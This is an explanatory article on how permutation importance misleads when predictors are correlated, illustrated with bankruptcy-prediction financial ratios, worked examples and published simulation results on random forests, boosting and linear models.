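# Permutation importance with correlated predictors: bankruptcy models and the explanation of learned AI systems

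## Bankruptcy models, financial ratios and permutation importance

Permutation importance scores each input of a predictive model by how much the model's accuracy depends on it. An analyst shuffles the values of one input across the cases in a data set and measures how much worse the trained model's predictions become. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced the procedure along with the random forest model. Permutation importance is popular partly because it takes little computation and can be used with any model. It works well when the inputs are independent of one another, but when they are correlated, the score can be too small or too large, and the shuffling can produce cases that could never occur.

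These problems are clear in bankruptcy prediction because the inputs are mostly financial ratios calculated from the same few accounts, and many of these ratios are related by exact formulas. Researchers who study neural networks face a similar difficulty when they remove or replace part of a network and measure the change in its output.

### What a bankruptcy model predicts

A bankruptcy model uses figures from a firm's annual accounts to score how likely the firm is to fail, usually within a year or two. The best-known example is the Z-score, which the finance professor Edward Altman published in 1968. *Predicting Financial Distress of Companies* (Altman, 2000) describes how he built it. His sample was 33 manufacturers that had filed for bankruptcy between 1946 and 1965 and 33 survivors of similar size from the same industries. From 22 candidate ratios, he kept the five that together best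 predicted bankruptcy.

| Ratio | What it measures | Weight in Z | Mean, bankrupt firms | Mean, surviving firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working capital / total assets | Short-term liquidity | 1.2 | −6.1% | 41.4% |
| Retained earnings / total assets | Profits kept over the firm's life | 1.4 | −62.6% | 35.5% |
| Earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT) / total assets | Earning power of the assets | 3.3 | −31.8% | 15.4% |
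| Market value of equity / total liabilities | How far assets can fall before debts exceed them | 0.6 | 40.1% | 247.7% |
| Sales / total assets | Sales generated per unit of assets | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Working capital here means current assets minus current liabilities. The weights come from discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best separates the two groups relative to the spread within each. Suppose a firm has ratios of 0.10, 0.20, 0.08, 0.90 and 1.30, in the order of the table. Its score is 0.12 + 0.28 + 0.264 + 0.54 + 1.30, or about 2.50. This is below 2.675, the cut-off that gave the fewest errors in the original tests, so the model would predict bankruptcy. The score is above 1.81, the stricter cut-off that Altman later preferred.

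The score correctly classified 95% of the original 66 firms using accounts from the last year before bankruptcy, and 72% of the bankrupt firms using accounts from one year earlier.

Ratios have stayed the standard input ever since. Du Jardin (2009) reviewed 190 studies in *Bankruptcy Prediction Models* and found ratios in 93% of them, with more than 500 different ratios in the final models. Ratios are used mainly because firms differ in size. A profit of one million means little unless we know whether the firm has assets of five million or five hundred million. Dividing by assets or sales makes firms roughly, but not fully, comparable, since some ratios change as firms grow.

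Studies define failure differently. Altman's first sample used legal filings, while his test on the years 1997 to 1999 used 120 firms that had defaulted on publicly held debt. Other researchers count a firm as failed when its equity turns negative, meaning that its liabilities exceed its assets, or when it misses payments to a bank. *35 years of studies on business failure* (Balcaen and Ooghe, 2006) lists the arbitrary definition of failure among the field's basic problems. The definition also affects importance scores. If failure means negative equity next year, this year's equity ratio is bound to look important because it is an earlier measurement of the quantity that defines the outcome.

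Failures are also rare among real firms, whereas Altman's sample was half bankrupt by design. If 20 firms in 1,000 fail in a given year, a model that labels every firm safe is right 98% of the time but identifies none of the failures. The Z-score with a cut-off of 1.81 caught 84% of the firms that defaulted from 1997 to 1999, and Altman found that 15 to 20% of all firms scored below that cut-off. If it caught 84% of the failures here and wrongly flagged 15% of the healthy firms, it would flag about 17 firms that go on to fail and 147 that do not.

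Many studies report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen failing firm a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUROC is convenient for comparing models because it needs no cut-off and does not depend on how many firms fail. However, even when it is high, most of the firms a model flags may survive.

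### From a weighted sum to many trees

In a linear score such as Z, an extra point of profitability adds the same amount to the score for every firm, however indebted. Models built from decision trees don't have this restriction. A decision tree sorts firms by a series of yes-or-no splits. For example, it might split firms by whether EBIT/assets is below 2%, then split only the firms below 2% by whether liabilities/assets is above 80%. Each end point of the tree gives a prediction. A single tree is easy to read but usually not very accurate, so the two methods now common in bankruptcy research each combine hundreds of trees.

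A random forest grows its trees independently. For each tree, the algorithm draws a new training set at random from the original, with replacement, so some firms appear several times and others not at all. At each split, it considers only a small random group of the inputs and picks the best split among those. With 41 ratios, one of the two settings that Breiman tried would give a group of six. The trees grow to full size without pruning, and the forest predicts the class that most trees predict. Breiman showed that the forest's error has an upper bound that shrinks as the individual trees become more accurate and their errors become less correlated. Choosing the inputs at random lowers that correlation. It also leads the forest to use both of two ratios that duplicate each other, because whenever one is missing from the group of six, the other can take its place.

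Gradient boosting grows its trees one after another, each correcting the sum of the earlier trees. Suppose the current model gives each of two firms a failure probability of 0.10, and one of them fails. The failed firm has a residual of 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and the survivor a residual of 0 − 0.10 = −0.10. The algorithm fits the next tree, usually a small one, to predict these residuals from the ratios, then adds a fraction of its output to the running total. The residuals give the direction of change in the predictions that reduces the loss fastest, hence "gradient". AdaBoost, an older form of boosting, instead gives more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong.

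Machine-learning models predict corporate failure well. In *Modelling failure rates with machine-learning models*, Sermpinis, Tsoukas and Zhang (2023) compared several of them with a standard statistical benchmark on 66,165 annual observations of UK firms, and the random forest performed best. But a forest of several hundred trees has no table of weights like Altman's, so they reported "mean decrease in accuracy", another name for permutation importance.

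### Breiman's procedure

In its general form the procedure has five steps.

1. Train a model and leave it fixed from here on.
2. Measure its error on a set of cases, preferably cases that it did not train on.
3. Shuffle the values of one input across those cases, leaving the outcomes and all other inputs where they are.
4. Run the altered cases through the same model and measure the error again.
5. Subtract the error in step 2 from the error in step 4. Restore the column and repeat for the next input.

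Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, write the score as a sum over the N cases. Divided by N, so that it becomes an average, the importance of input j is

Iⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ⁽ʲ⁾)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

Here f is the fixed model, xᵢ is the list of inputs for case i, and yᵢ is the true outcome. L is the loss, for instance 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. xᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is xᵢ with its jth value replaced by one shuffled in from another case. The new value can come from any case, so this is unrestricted permutation.

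In this invented example, the model computes a risk score equal to twice liabilities/assets, minus equity/assets, minus EBIT/assets, and predicts failure when the score exceeds 1.2. The last two columns show the results of shuffling only liabilities/assets.

| Firm | Equity / assets | Liabilities / assets | EBIT / assets | Outcome | Score | Shuffled liabilities / assets | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
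| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 | survived | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 | survived | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.02 | failed | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.15 | survived | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | −0.05 | failed | 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.01 | failed | 1.84 | 0.85 | 1.64 |

Before the shuffle, the model's only mistake is missing Firm 3. Afterwards it also raises a false alarm for Firm 1 and misses Firm 5. The error rate rises from 1/6 to 3/6, so the importance of liabilities/assets is 0.33. Because the result can vary from one shuffle to another, software usually repeats the shuffle several times and reports the mean. Over all 720 possible orderings of the six values, the mean rise is 0.22.

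The same table can be used to compute importance with AUROC instead of the error rate. There are nine pairs of one failed firm and one survivor. The original scores rank eight of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.89, and the scores after the shuffle rank seven correctly, for 0.78, so the importance is the difference, 0.11. When failures are rare, AUROC is often more useful than the error rate. A forest that predicts survival for nearly every firm will still do so after the shuffle, so its error rate may hardly change even though its ranking of the firms has become much worse.

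Breiman's own version used the firms that each tree had not trained on, so it needed no separate test set. Each tree trains on N firms drawn with replacement from N, and the chance that a given firm is never drawn is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 37% for large N. The firms left out are the tree's "out-of-bag" cases. After growing a tree, Breiman shuffled one input among its out-of-bag cases and ran them down the tree. Each case then received the class that won the most votes among the trees that had not trained on it, and Breiman compared the resulting error rate with the out-of-bag error on intact data. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman and Adele Cutler later found the misclassification rate too volatile with many variables and recommended measuring loss by the margin instead, which is the probability that the forest gives to the true class minus the highest probability it gives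 to any other.

Permutation importance worked well in one of Breiman's examples, which used the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues to predict each member's party. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error. A forest trained on that vote alone had an error of 4.3%, about the same as a forest trained on all 16, so permutation importance had correctly identified the input that mattered.

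### How ratios depend on one another

Financial ratios are a harder case because accounting identities make some of them exact functions of others. These links take four forms, which can all occur in one data set. *The influence of variable selection methods on the accuracy of bankruptcy prediction models* (du Jardin, 2012), a study of French retailers, lists 41 candidate ratios that serve as a convenient example.

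Because assets equal liabilities plus equity, the ratios equity/assets and liabilities/assets are complements that sum to one for every firm, so their correlation is exactly −1. Du Jardin's list includes both shareholder funds/total assets and total debt/total assets, which are exact complements if debt covers everything the firm owes and near-complements otherwise.

Unrestricted permutation produced impossible firms in the shuffled table. Firm 1 kept its equity ratio of 0.55 but received Firm 6's liabilities ratio of 0.95, so the two sum to 1.50. No firm can have these ratios, because equity and liabilities must add up to total assets. The other five firms also break this identity, with sums between 0.65 and 1.10. The model still scored all six, and its false alarm on Firm 1 counted toward the importance of liabilities/assets.

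Some financial ratios are reciprocals of each other, up to a constant factor. Analysts measure how quickly customers pay either by receivables turnover, which is sales divided by receivables, or by days outstanding, which is 365 times receivables divided by sales. A turnover of 8 equals about 45.6 days. The relation is a curve, so the ordinary correlation coefficient understates it, but a decision tree separates the same firms whether it splits at a turnover of 8 or at 45.6 days. An analyst who screens for duplicates by linear correlation alone can therefore miss two columns that a forest can use interchangeably.

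**Shared denominators.** Four of Altman's five ratios divide by total assets, as do eight of the twelve firm-level predictors in the UK study by Sermpinis and his co-authors. In du Jardin's list of 41 ratios, 14 divide by total assets and another 14 by total sales. If a firm understates its total assets by 20%, all 14 ratios that divide by total assets come out 25% too large in absolute value.

Shared terms can also produce exact identities among three ratios. EBIT/assets equals EBIT/sales multiplied by sales/assets, and all three are in du Jardin's list. A firm with a 5% margin and sales of twice its assets must earn 10% on those assets. If a shuffle changes that return to −30% and leaves the other two ratios alone, the three figures cannot all be correct. Checking the columns two at a time might not reveal this, since each pair can look ordinary.

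Some financial measures are calculated by adding and subtracting others. The cash conversion cycle, the number of days a firm's money is tied up in trading, equals days of inventory plus days of receivables minus days of payables. If these are 60, 45 and 30, the cycle is 75 days. If shuffling the inventory column then gives the firm a value of 20, the cycle should drop to 35, but the cycle column still holds 75. Du Jardin's list similarly includes inventory, receivables and payables, each divided by sales, alongside net operating working capital divided by sales, which is roughly the sum of the first two minus the third.

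### What the older literature knew

Statisticians call strong linear relations among inputs multicollinearity, and researchers on business failure knew about it long before permutation importance existed. Altman expected some of his candidate ratios to be highly correlated and inspected their correlations when choosing the final five, but he did not consider the problem serious in discriminant analysis. That view is defensible when the goal is to classify firms, because different weights can produce the same scores. In the score a + b × (equity/assets) + c × (liabilities/assets), for example, adding 5 to both b and c and subtracting 5 from a leaves every firm's score unchanged, because the two ratios always sum to one. The data can therefore determine the predictions without determining the weights, so the value of b is arbitrary and does not measure the importance of equity.

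Altman also found that a ratio's value depends on which other ratios are in the model. Sales/assets hardly differed between his two groups, and he would have left it out if he had tested each ratio alone. Combined with the other four, it made the second-largest contribution to the model. Du Jardin found the same ratio just as uninformative on its own among French retailers, where a test for a difference between failed and healthy firms gave a p-value of 0.994. He concluded that researchers cannot judge a variable without considering the other variables and the modelling technique.

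In the 35 years of work that Balcaen and Ooghe reviewed, the most popular tools were discriminant analysis and the logit model, a regression that outputs a probability of failure. Multicollinearity is visible in a logit model because standard errors grow large and a coefficient may change sign when the analyst adds or drops a few firms. The usual remedy was to drop some ratios before fitting, and *Bankruptcy Prediction Models* still recommends looking for a subset of ratios that are as independent as possible.

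A random forest has no coefficients to become unstable, so it lacks this warning sign of correlated ratios. It often predicts well from all 41 ratios at once, which leaves little reason to remove any. But the correlations are still in the data, and they affect the results again when someone tries to work out which ratios the predictions depend on.

In the diabetes data in Breiman's 2001 paper, permutation importance ranked variable 2 first, variable 8 second and variable 6 third. A forest using only variable 2 had an error of 29.7%. Adding variable 8 reduced the error only to 29.4%, while adding variable 6 instead reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman's explanation was that variable 8 carried some of the same information as variable 2, so it added little despite its high rank.

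When ratios are as closely related as those in a set of accounts, a permutation score can be too low or too high. It can be too low because of compensation, in which the model still gets most of the shuffled ratio's information from a near-duplicate that was left intact. Shuffling can also inflate the score by creating firms like the altered Firm 1, which are far from anything in the training data. The model then has to extrapolate, and Hooker and Mentch attribute the inflated scores of correlated inputs in their simulations to the resulting poor predictions. Both effects can occur for the same ratio at once, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone which is larger.

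## How redundancy makes an important ratio look unimportant

Because near-duplicates compensate for one another, every ratio in a related group can get a low score even when the model depends heavily on the group.

*Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, an example from the Python library scikit-learn, shows how large the effect can be. A random forest classifies breast tumours from 30 measurements with 97% accuracy, yet shuffling any single measurement lowers accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. Every measurement looks unimportant because many of the 30 are near-duplicates, such as radius, perimeter and area. When the developers grouped the correlated measurements and trained a new forest on one from each group, its accuracy was still 97%.

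### Two ratios with a correlation of 0.9

The arithmetic is simplest in a linear model. In this example, two ratios, x₁ and x₂, are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation ρ is 0.9. A least-squares model predicts the outcome as 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the loss is squared error.

Shuffling x₁ gives each firm a value x₁′ from another firm, which changes its prediction by 0.5(x₁ − x₁′). The errors of a least-squares model are uncorrelated with its inputs, so the average squared error rises by the average square of this change. Since x₁ and x₁′ are independent and each has variance 1, their difference has variance 2. With b for the coefficient, the importance is

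2b² = 2 × 0.25 = 0.5

and x₂ gets the same score. Now suppose the analyst shuffles the two ratios as a block, so that each firm receives both values from the same other firm. The cost is twice the variance of the whole prediction:

2(b₁² + b₂² + 2ρb₁b₂) = 2(0.25 + 0.25 + 0.45) = 1.9

The two single scores add up to 1.0, but shuffling the pair together gives a score of 1.9. The extra 0.9 is the term 4ρb₁b₂, which neither single score includes.

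Squaring the error makes the shortfall worse. If a firm has a value of 2 on both ratios, the model predicts 2. If the shuffle replaces x₁ with 0, the prediction falls to 1. If both ratios became 0, it would fall to 0. The single shuffle moves the prediction half as far, so the squared change is only a quarter as large. If ten identical ratios shared the weight equally, each would score 1% of what the block scores, and their scores would add up to only 10% of the block's score.

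### Equity and liabilities

When two predictors carry exactly the same information, their importance scores can take almost any value. Let E be equity/assets and L be liabilities/assets. They sum to 1, so linear models with the same difference between their weights on E and L make identical predictions for every real firm once the constant is adjusted.

The table compares four such models for a case in which the best least-squares prediction of some measure of financial health is E itself, and E has a standard deviation of 0.2 across firms.

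| Weights on E and L | Constant | Prediction for a firm with E = 0.3 | Importance of E | Importance of L | Importance of both as a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0 and −1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 10 and 9 | −9 | 0.3 | 8.00 | 6.48 | 0.08 |

Permutation importance makes equity look like the only ratio that matters in the first model and irrelevant in the second. In the third, both ratios look minor. In the fourth, both scores are very large because shuffling one of two large terms stops them from cancelling as they normally do. This last result depends on firms that cannot exist, a problem the next section discusses.

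Changing the loss does not solve the problem. Suppose the analyst uses AUROC and shuffles E in the fourth model. Only the 9L term still uses the firm's real data, and it gives a better score to firms with more debt. The model then tends to rank firms in reverse, and the AUROC falls below 0.5. The same shuffle changes nothing in the second model.

We cannot use data on real firms to choose between the four models, so the choice depends on the fitting method. Software that drops redundant columns produces one of the first two. Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared coefficients, produces equal and opposite weights like those of the third. Large weights like those of the fourth can appear when the method has no such penalty and rounding in the accounts makes E and L sum to not quite 1. Accurate predictions are therefore not evidence that the importance scores are meaningful.

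### How scores fall with correlation and group size

Hooker and Mentch proved that, for a least-squares linear model, an input's score depends only on its coefficient and variance. Correlation with other inputs can still affect the score indirectly, because the coefficients depend on it. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre worked out this dependence in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013).

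They began with additive models, in which the prediction is a sum of separate functions fⱼ(xⱼ), one for each input. A shuffle of xⱼ changes only one term, so by the same reasoning as before the importance is 2Var[fⱼ(xⱼ)]. If the inputs and the outcome are jointly normal, each function is a coefficient times its input. Two inputs with variance 1, correlation c and the same covariance τ with the outcome then each have the coefficient τ/(1 + c), and the importance of each is

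I = 2(τ / (1 + c))²

With τ = 0.7, the importance is 0.98 when the inputs are uncorrelated and 0.27 when their correlation is 0.9. Each input is as closely related to the outcome as before, but its score has fallen by almost three quarters. For a group of p inputs that all have correlation c with one another, the formula becomes

I = 2(τ / (1 − c + pc))²

so the score also falls as the group grows. With τ = 0.7 and c = 0.5, it is 0.44 in a group of two, 0.03 in a group of ten and 0.001 in a group of 62.

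These formulas describe the ideal predictor, and Gregorutti and colleagues had no proof that a forest's scores approach them when inputs are correlated. They therefore trained forests of 1,000 trees on simulated data, varying the correlation, the covariance with the outcome and the group size. The average scores over 100 simulations followed the formulas. The derivation applies to numerical outcomes, but most bankruptcy models are classifiers. When the loss is the error rate, a shuffle affects it only by changing the predicted class. Gregorutti and colleagues found no comparable formula for this case, so the evidence for classifiers comes from simulations.

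Negative correlation can have the opposite effect. If two inputs both rise with the outcome but tend to move in opposite directions, c is negative and the formula gives a higher score than for independent inputs. With τ = 0.4, the importance rises from 0.32 at c = 0 to 1.28 at c = −0.5, because each input is more informative when combined with the other. Equity/assets and liabilities/assets have a correlation of −1, but they also have opposite relations to failure, so reversing the sign of one makes them ordinary duplicates and this effect does not apply.

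### When weaker inputs rank higher

Low scores are harmful mainly because they can change the ranking of the inputs. In 2011, Toloşi and Lengauer described two ways this happens, which they called "correlation bias". The most informative inputs can score below less informative ones if they belong to a correlated group, and their scores depend on the group's size. Gregorutti and colleagues derived both effects from their formulas.

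In one of their examples, two inputs each have a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Four independent inputs each have a covariance of 0.6 with the outcome. The formulas give an importance of 0.27 for each of the first two and 0.72 for each of the other four, so the two inputs with the highest covariance rank fifth and sixth. If the analyst deletes one of the pair and retrains the model, the importance of the other rises to 0.98 and it ranks first.

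This matters to anyone who uses the scores to choose a short list of ratios. Gregorutti and colleagues compared two ways to make that choice. The first ranks the inputs once, using a forest trained on all of them, and deletes them starting with the lowest-ranked. The second retrains the forest and recalculates the scores after each deletion, so an input's score can rise once its near-duplicates are gone. They ran both methods 100 times on each data set, and the table gives the average errors when five inputs remained.

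| Data | Structure of the inputs | Error, ranked once | Error, ranking recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated classes, based on Toloşi and Lengauer | Groups of 100 strong, 100 weaker and 50 irrelevant inputs | 18.7% | 11.5% |
| Simulated classes | Four groups of 15, 10 weaker independent inputs, 430 irrelevant | 27.0% | 20.7% |
| Simulated numerical outcome | Four groups of 5, two groups of 15, 50 irrelevant | 0.778 (squared error) | 0.681 (squared error) |
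| Landsat satellite images | Four spectral bands, each measured at 9 neighbouring pixels | 48% | 13% |

The first simulation imitates gene data, with only 100 cases for 250 inputs. The inputs in each group are noisy copies of one hidden variable, and the class depends on the hidden variables of the first two groups, with weights of 5 and 4. With the single ranking, the most accurate model had about 60 inputs, while recalculation gave a model of similar accuracy with fewer than 20.

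In the third simulation, every relevant input had the same covariance with the outcome, 0.3, and the same correlation with the rest of its group, 0.9. The formula gives an importance of about 0.0085 for an input in a group of five and 0.00097 for one in a group of 15. This nearly ninefold difference comes entirely from the number of near-duplicates. As a result, the inputs selected using the single ranking came mostly from the small groups and rarely from the large ones.

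In the real satellite image data, none of the nine inputs from one spectral band ever appeared in the top ten of the single ranking. Recalculation did not always help. In a harder simulation with 800 inputs and 100 cases, both methods had an error of about 46%.

Financial ratios are less evenly correlated than these simulated groups, but the effect of group size is a particular concern for them. If an analyst includes five profitability ratios and only one measure of firm size, that choice alone is likely to lower each profitability ratio's importance score.

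### How trees divide splits between near-duplicates

Trees have no coefficients, but the algorithm that builds them must select among near-duplicate ratios at every split. A ratio and its reciprocal are interchangeable on the training firms, because trees use only the order of the values and taking reciprocals of positive values reverses that order. The results can differ slightly for new firms, because software usually places the threshold midway between two neighbouring training values. If two neighbouring training firms have receivables turnovers of 6 and 10, the threshold is 8. In days outstanding, the same firms are at 60.8 and 36.5, and the midpoint of 48.7 days corresponds to a turnover of 7.5. A new firm with a turnover of 7.7 would go to different branches depending on which ratio the tree used.

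The equivalence fails when values can be negative. Suppose three firms have equity/debt ratios of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. A single split at 0.3 separates the two weak firms from the strong one. Their debt/equity ratios are −10, 10 and 2, which puts the strong firm in the middle, so no single split can separate it from the other two. This matters in bankruptcy data because negative equity is common among failing firms.

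In a random forest, near-duplicate ratios end up with similar numbers of splits, mainly because they seldom compete directly. With 41 ratios and a random six available at each split, at least one of a given pair is available 27% of the time, but both are available only 1.8% of the time. So at about 93% of the splits where at least one is available, the other is not. Breiman noted that two identical variables would be picked about equally often and that shuffling each would raise the error by the same amount.

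If half the trees used one duplicate and half used the other, shuffling the first would leave half the forest unaffected. Each duplicate would get half of the full importance if the software averaged the rise in squared error tree by tree, but only a quarter, as in the linear case, if it measured the rise in squared error of the forest's combined prediction.

Boosted trees can divide the splits much less evenly. According to the documentation of XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting library, once one of two perfectly correlated features has captured a pattern, later trees tend not to learn it again, so all the importance goes to one feature. This explanation is incomplete for exact duplicates, because both are equally useful for fitting whatever pattern remains in the residuals. Each later split is therefore also a tie, and the result depends on how the software breaks ties. The forum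 thread *Collinearity and Gradient Boosted Machines* reports that scikit-learn's histogram-based boosting had no randomness at this step and always took the duplicate it examined first. Random tie-breaking would spread the splits over both.

Near-duplicate inputs can share importance almost evenly in boosted models, and this dilution affects Shapley values as well as permutation importance. Shapley values divide an individual prediction among the inputs by averaging each input's effect over many combinations of the others. In *Multicollinearity Correction and Combined Feature Effect in Shapley Values*, Basu and Maji (2020) added a near-perfect copy of one input to a data set of house prices and retrained five kinds of model. For one randomly chosen house, the original input's Shapley value went from −273 to −138 in gradient boosting and from −211 to −108 in a random forest. In both models,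 the copy's value was about the same as the original's new value.

When duplicates are imperfect, the one a boosted model chooses first can end up looking more important than the others. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that the first feature chosen from a correlated group changes the residuals in a way that slightly favours it in later rounds. They simulated five equally informative inputs with correlations of 0.9. As they added trees to a single boosted model, the top input's share of the group's importance rose steadily, but it stayed flat when they averaged importance over separately trained models with the same total number of trees. Training each tree on a random subset of columns weakens the effect, because the leading feature is sometimes unavailable, but does not remove it.

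*The Attribution Impossibility*, a companion paper by the same three authors (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), gives a formula for predicting the size of the imbalance. In their idealised model, the first feature chosen gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as each of the others, or 5.3 times as many at a correlation of 0.9. They measured much lower ratios: 2.0 for trees with a single split, 1.3 for trees three levels deep and 2.5 for trees ten levels deep. The imbalance is real, but the formula greatly overstates it at high correlations.

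### Different seeds, different rankings

When two ratios are nearly tied in importance, the random seed can change which one ranks higher. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted models on the breast tumour data with different seeds. The largest perimeter and the largest area in each sample have a correlation of 0.98, and their order by Shapley values differed in 48% of comparisons between two models, close to the 50% expected if the order were random. High correlation alone did not cause reversals. Mean area and another measurement had a correlation of 0.82 but changed places only 2% of the time, because one was clearly more important.

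Permutation importance was even less stable than Shapley values. Of the 435 pairs of measurements, 91% changed order in more than a tenth of the comparisons, against 41% with Shapley values. Redundancy probably explains part of this gap, since it pushes many permutation scores close to zero, where a little noise can reorder them. The seed also changed which cases were used for training and testing. In a separate run with fixed training and test sets, 23% of pairs were unstable under Shapley values, compared with 37% when the sets varied.

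Averaging the scores over many seeds makes the ranking more reproducible, but it does not undo the dilution. If every model divides its reliance equally between two correlated ratios, both will have low scores in every model, so their average scores will also be low.

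## How impossible firms distort a ratio's score

The four linear models of equity and liabilities give identical predictions for every real firm, but their predictions differ for impossible firms. For a firm with an equity ratio of 0.3 and a liabilities ratio of 0.7, all four predict 0.3. If a shuffle raises the firm's equity ratio to 0.7, the two ratios sum to 1.4, and the models predict 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 4.3. Data cannot show which prediction is right, because no such firm exists.

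Any prediction for an impossible firm is an extrapolation, because the model had no such cases to learn from. Permutation importance compares these predictions with the outcomes of real firms, so the score depends partly on how the model happens to extrapolate.

This can happen without an exact identity. Suppose two ratios are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, and call a firm mismatched if one ratio is more than a standard deviation above its mean while the other is more than a standard deviation below. Fewer than one real firm in 100,000 is mismatched, but shuffling either ratio raises the share to about one in 20. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from shuffled data about people, retired children and people who graduated from high school before they were born.

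### Ten inputs with known effects

With real data, nobody knows how important each input should be. Hooker and Mentch therefore simulated data from a formula of their own:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

Each input is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and accounts for only about 1% of the variance in y. All the inputs are independent except x₁ and x₂, whose correlation Hooker and Mentch set to either 0 or 0.9. They generated 50 data sets of 2,000 cases and trained three models on each: a random forest, a linear regression and a small neural network. The network passed weighted sums of the inputs through 20 curved functions and added the results.

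When x₁ and x₂ were independent, permutation importance ranked the inputs in the order of their coefficients for all three models. At a correlation of 0.9, only the linear regression kept this order. The forest and the network ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, even though all five have the same coefficient. They often ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₉ too. Importance in a linear formula rises with the square of the coefficient, so x₉ should have scored 44% higher than x₁.

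Hooker and Mentch then lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8 and tried seven correlations and six sample sizes, from 100 to 5,000 cases. These coefficients now equaled that of x₈, and the three inputs tied for ranks 3 to 5, counting from the least important, so x₁ and x₂ should have had an average rank of 4. In small samples, even a weak correlation made them look more important than x₃, x₄ and x₅, whose coefficients were larger. With more data, this error disappeared at weak correlations, but at strong correlations the average rank fell only partway and stayed at 5 or above.

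A wrong ranking can lead an analyst to delete the wrong inputs. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019), a revised version of the same paper, describes an analyst who repeatedly removes the lowest-ranked input. The analyst would keep both x₁ and x₂, although either adds little once the other is in the model, and would discard inputs that predict better. By contrast, in the simulations by Gregorutti and colleagues, inputs in large correlated groups were removed too early. The two results conflict mainly because the simulations hold different things constant as the correlation rises.

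### Why the linear regression kept the right order

Hooker and Mentch's Theorem 1 explains the linear result. It extends the 2b² formula for inputs with variance 1 to inputs with any variance. For a least-squares model and squared error, the average importance of input j over all possible shuffles is

Iⱼ = 2β̂ⱼ² × (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)²

where β̂ⱼ is the fitted coefficient and x̄ⱼ is the input's mean. The formula contains no other input and no correlation. Replacing xⱼ changes a prediction by β̂ⱼ times the change in xⱼ, and this is equally true for possible and impossible firms.

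The theorem guarantees only that the score matches the fitted coefficient, which may be wrong. In the simulation, the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ had a standard error of only about 0.02 at a correlation of 0.9, because the noise was small and there were 2,000 cases. The theorem also holds for the equity model with weights of 10 and 9, although those weights are arbitrary.

The linear regression also had an advantage it would rarely have in practice, because the true relationship was linear. Its predictions were therefore accurate even in regions with no training cases. If the real relationship were curved, the regression would still extend a straight line into those regions, and its scores could misrepresent the real relationship even though they matched the fitted coefficients exactly.

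### How a forest gives weight to an irrelevant input

Hooker and Mentch used a simpler example to see what goes wrong in a forest. In it, y equals x₁ plus a little noise, and the other input, x₂, has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁ but no effect on y. They trained forests on 100 data sets of 200 cases each.

On a plot of x₂ against x₁, the cases lie near the diagonal from bottom left to top right, and the other two corners are almost empty. Shuffling x₂ spreads the cases over the whole square, including those corners.

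A tree divides this square into rectangles, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each one. Every leaf contains at least one training case, so a leaf that covers an empty corner must extend to the diagonal. From the top-left corner, it can extend down to cases where both inputs are low or across to cases where both are high. The direction depends on whether the tree used x₁ or x₂ to separate low cases from high ones. Trees do use x₂, because it is a good substitute for x₁ and because the random choice of inputs at each split sometimes leaves x₁ out.

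Suppose a case has x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = 0.1 and an outcome of 0.1, and that half the trees separate low from high by x₁ and half by x₂. The table shows roughly what the forest predicts after each shuffle.

| Case | Trees that use x₁ | Trees that use x₂ | Forest | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| x₂ shuffled to 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| x₁ shuffled to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.16 |

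Shuffling the irrelevant input adds as much error as shuffling the relevant one. A model that used only x₁ would have an error of 0.64 after shuffling x₁ and no error after shuffling x₂, so in this example x₂ scores too high and x₁ too low. A real forest would usually split on x₁ more often than on x₂, because x₁ predicts better whenever both inputs are available.

Hooker and Mentch found the same pattern in their forests. Among the training cases, the predictions depended almost entirely on x₁, as they should, but outside that region they depended on both inputs. Hooker and colleagues therefore distinguish between shuffling an input of the true formula and shuffling an input of a model estimated from data. Shuffling x₂ in the true formula changes nothing, so x₂ has an importance of exactly zero there, and its positive score comes from the forest.

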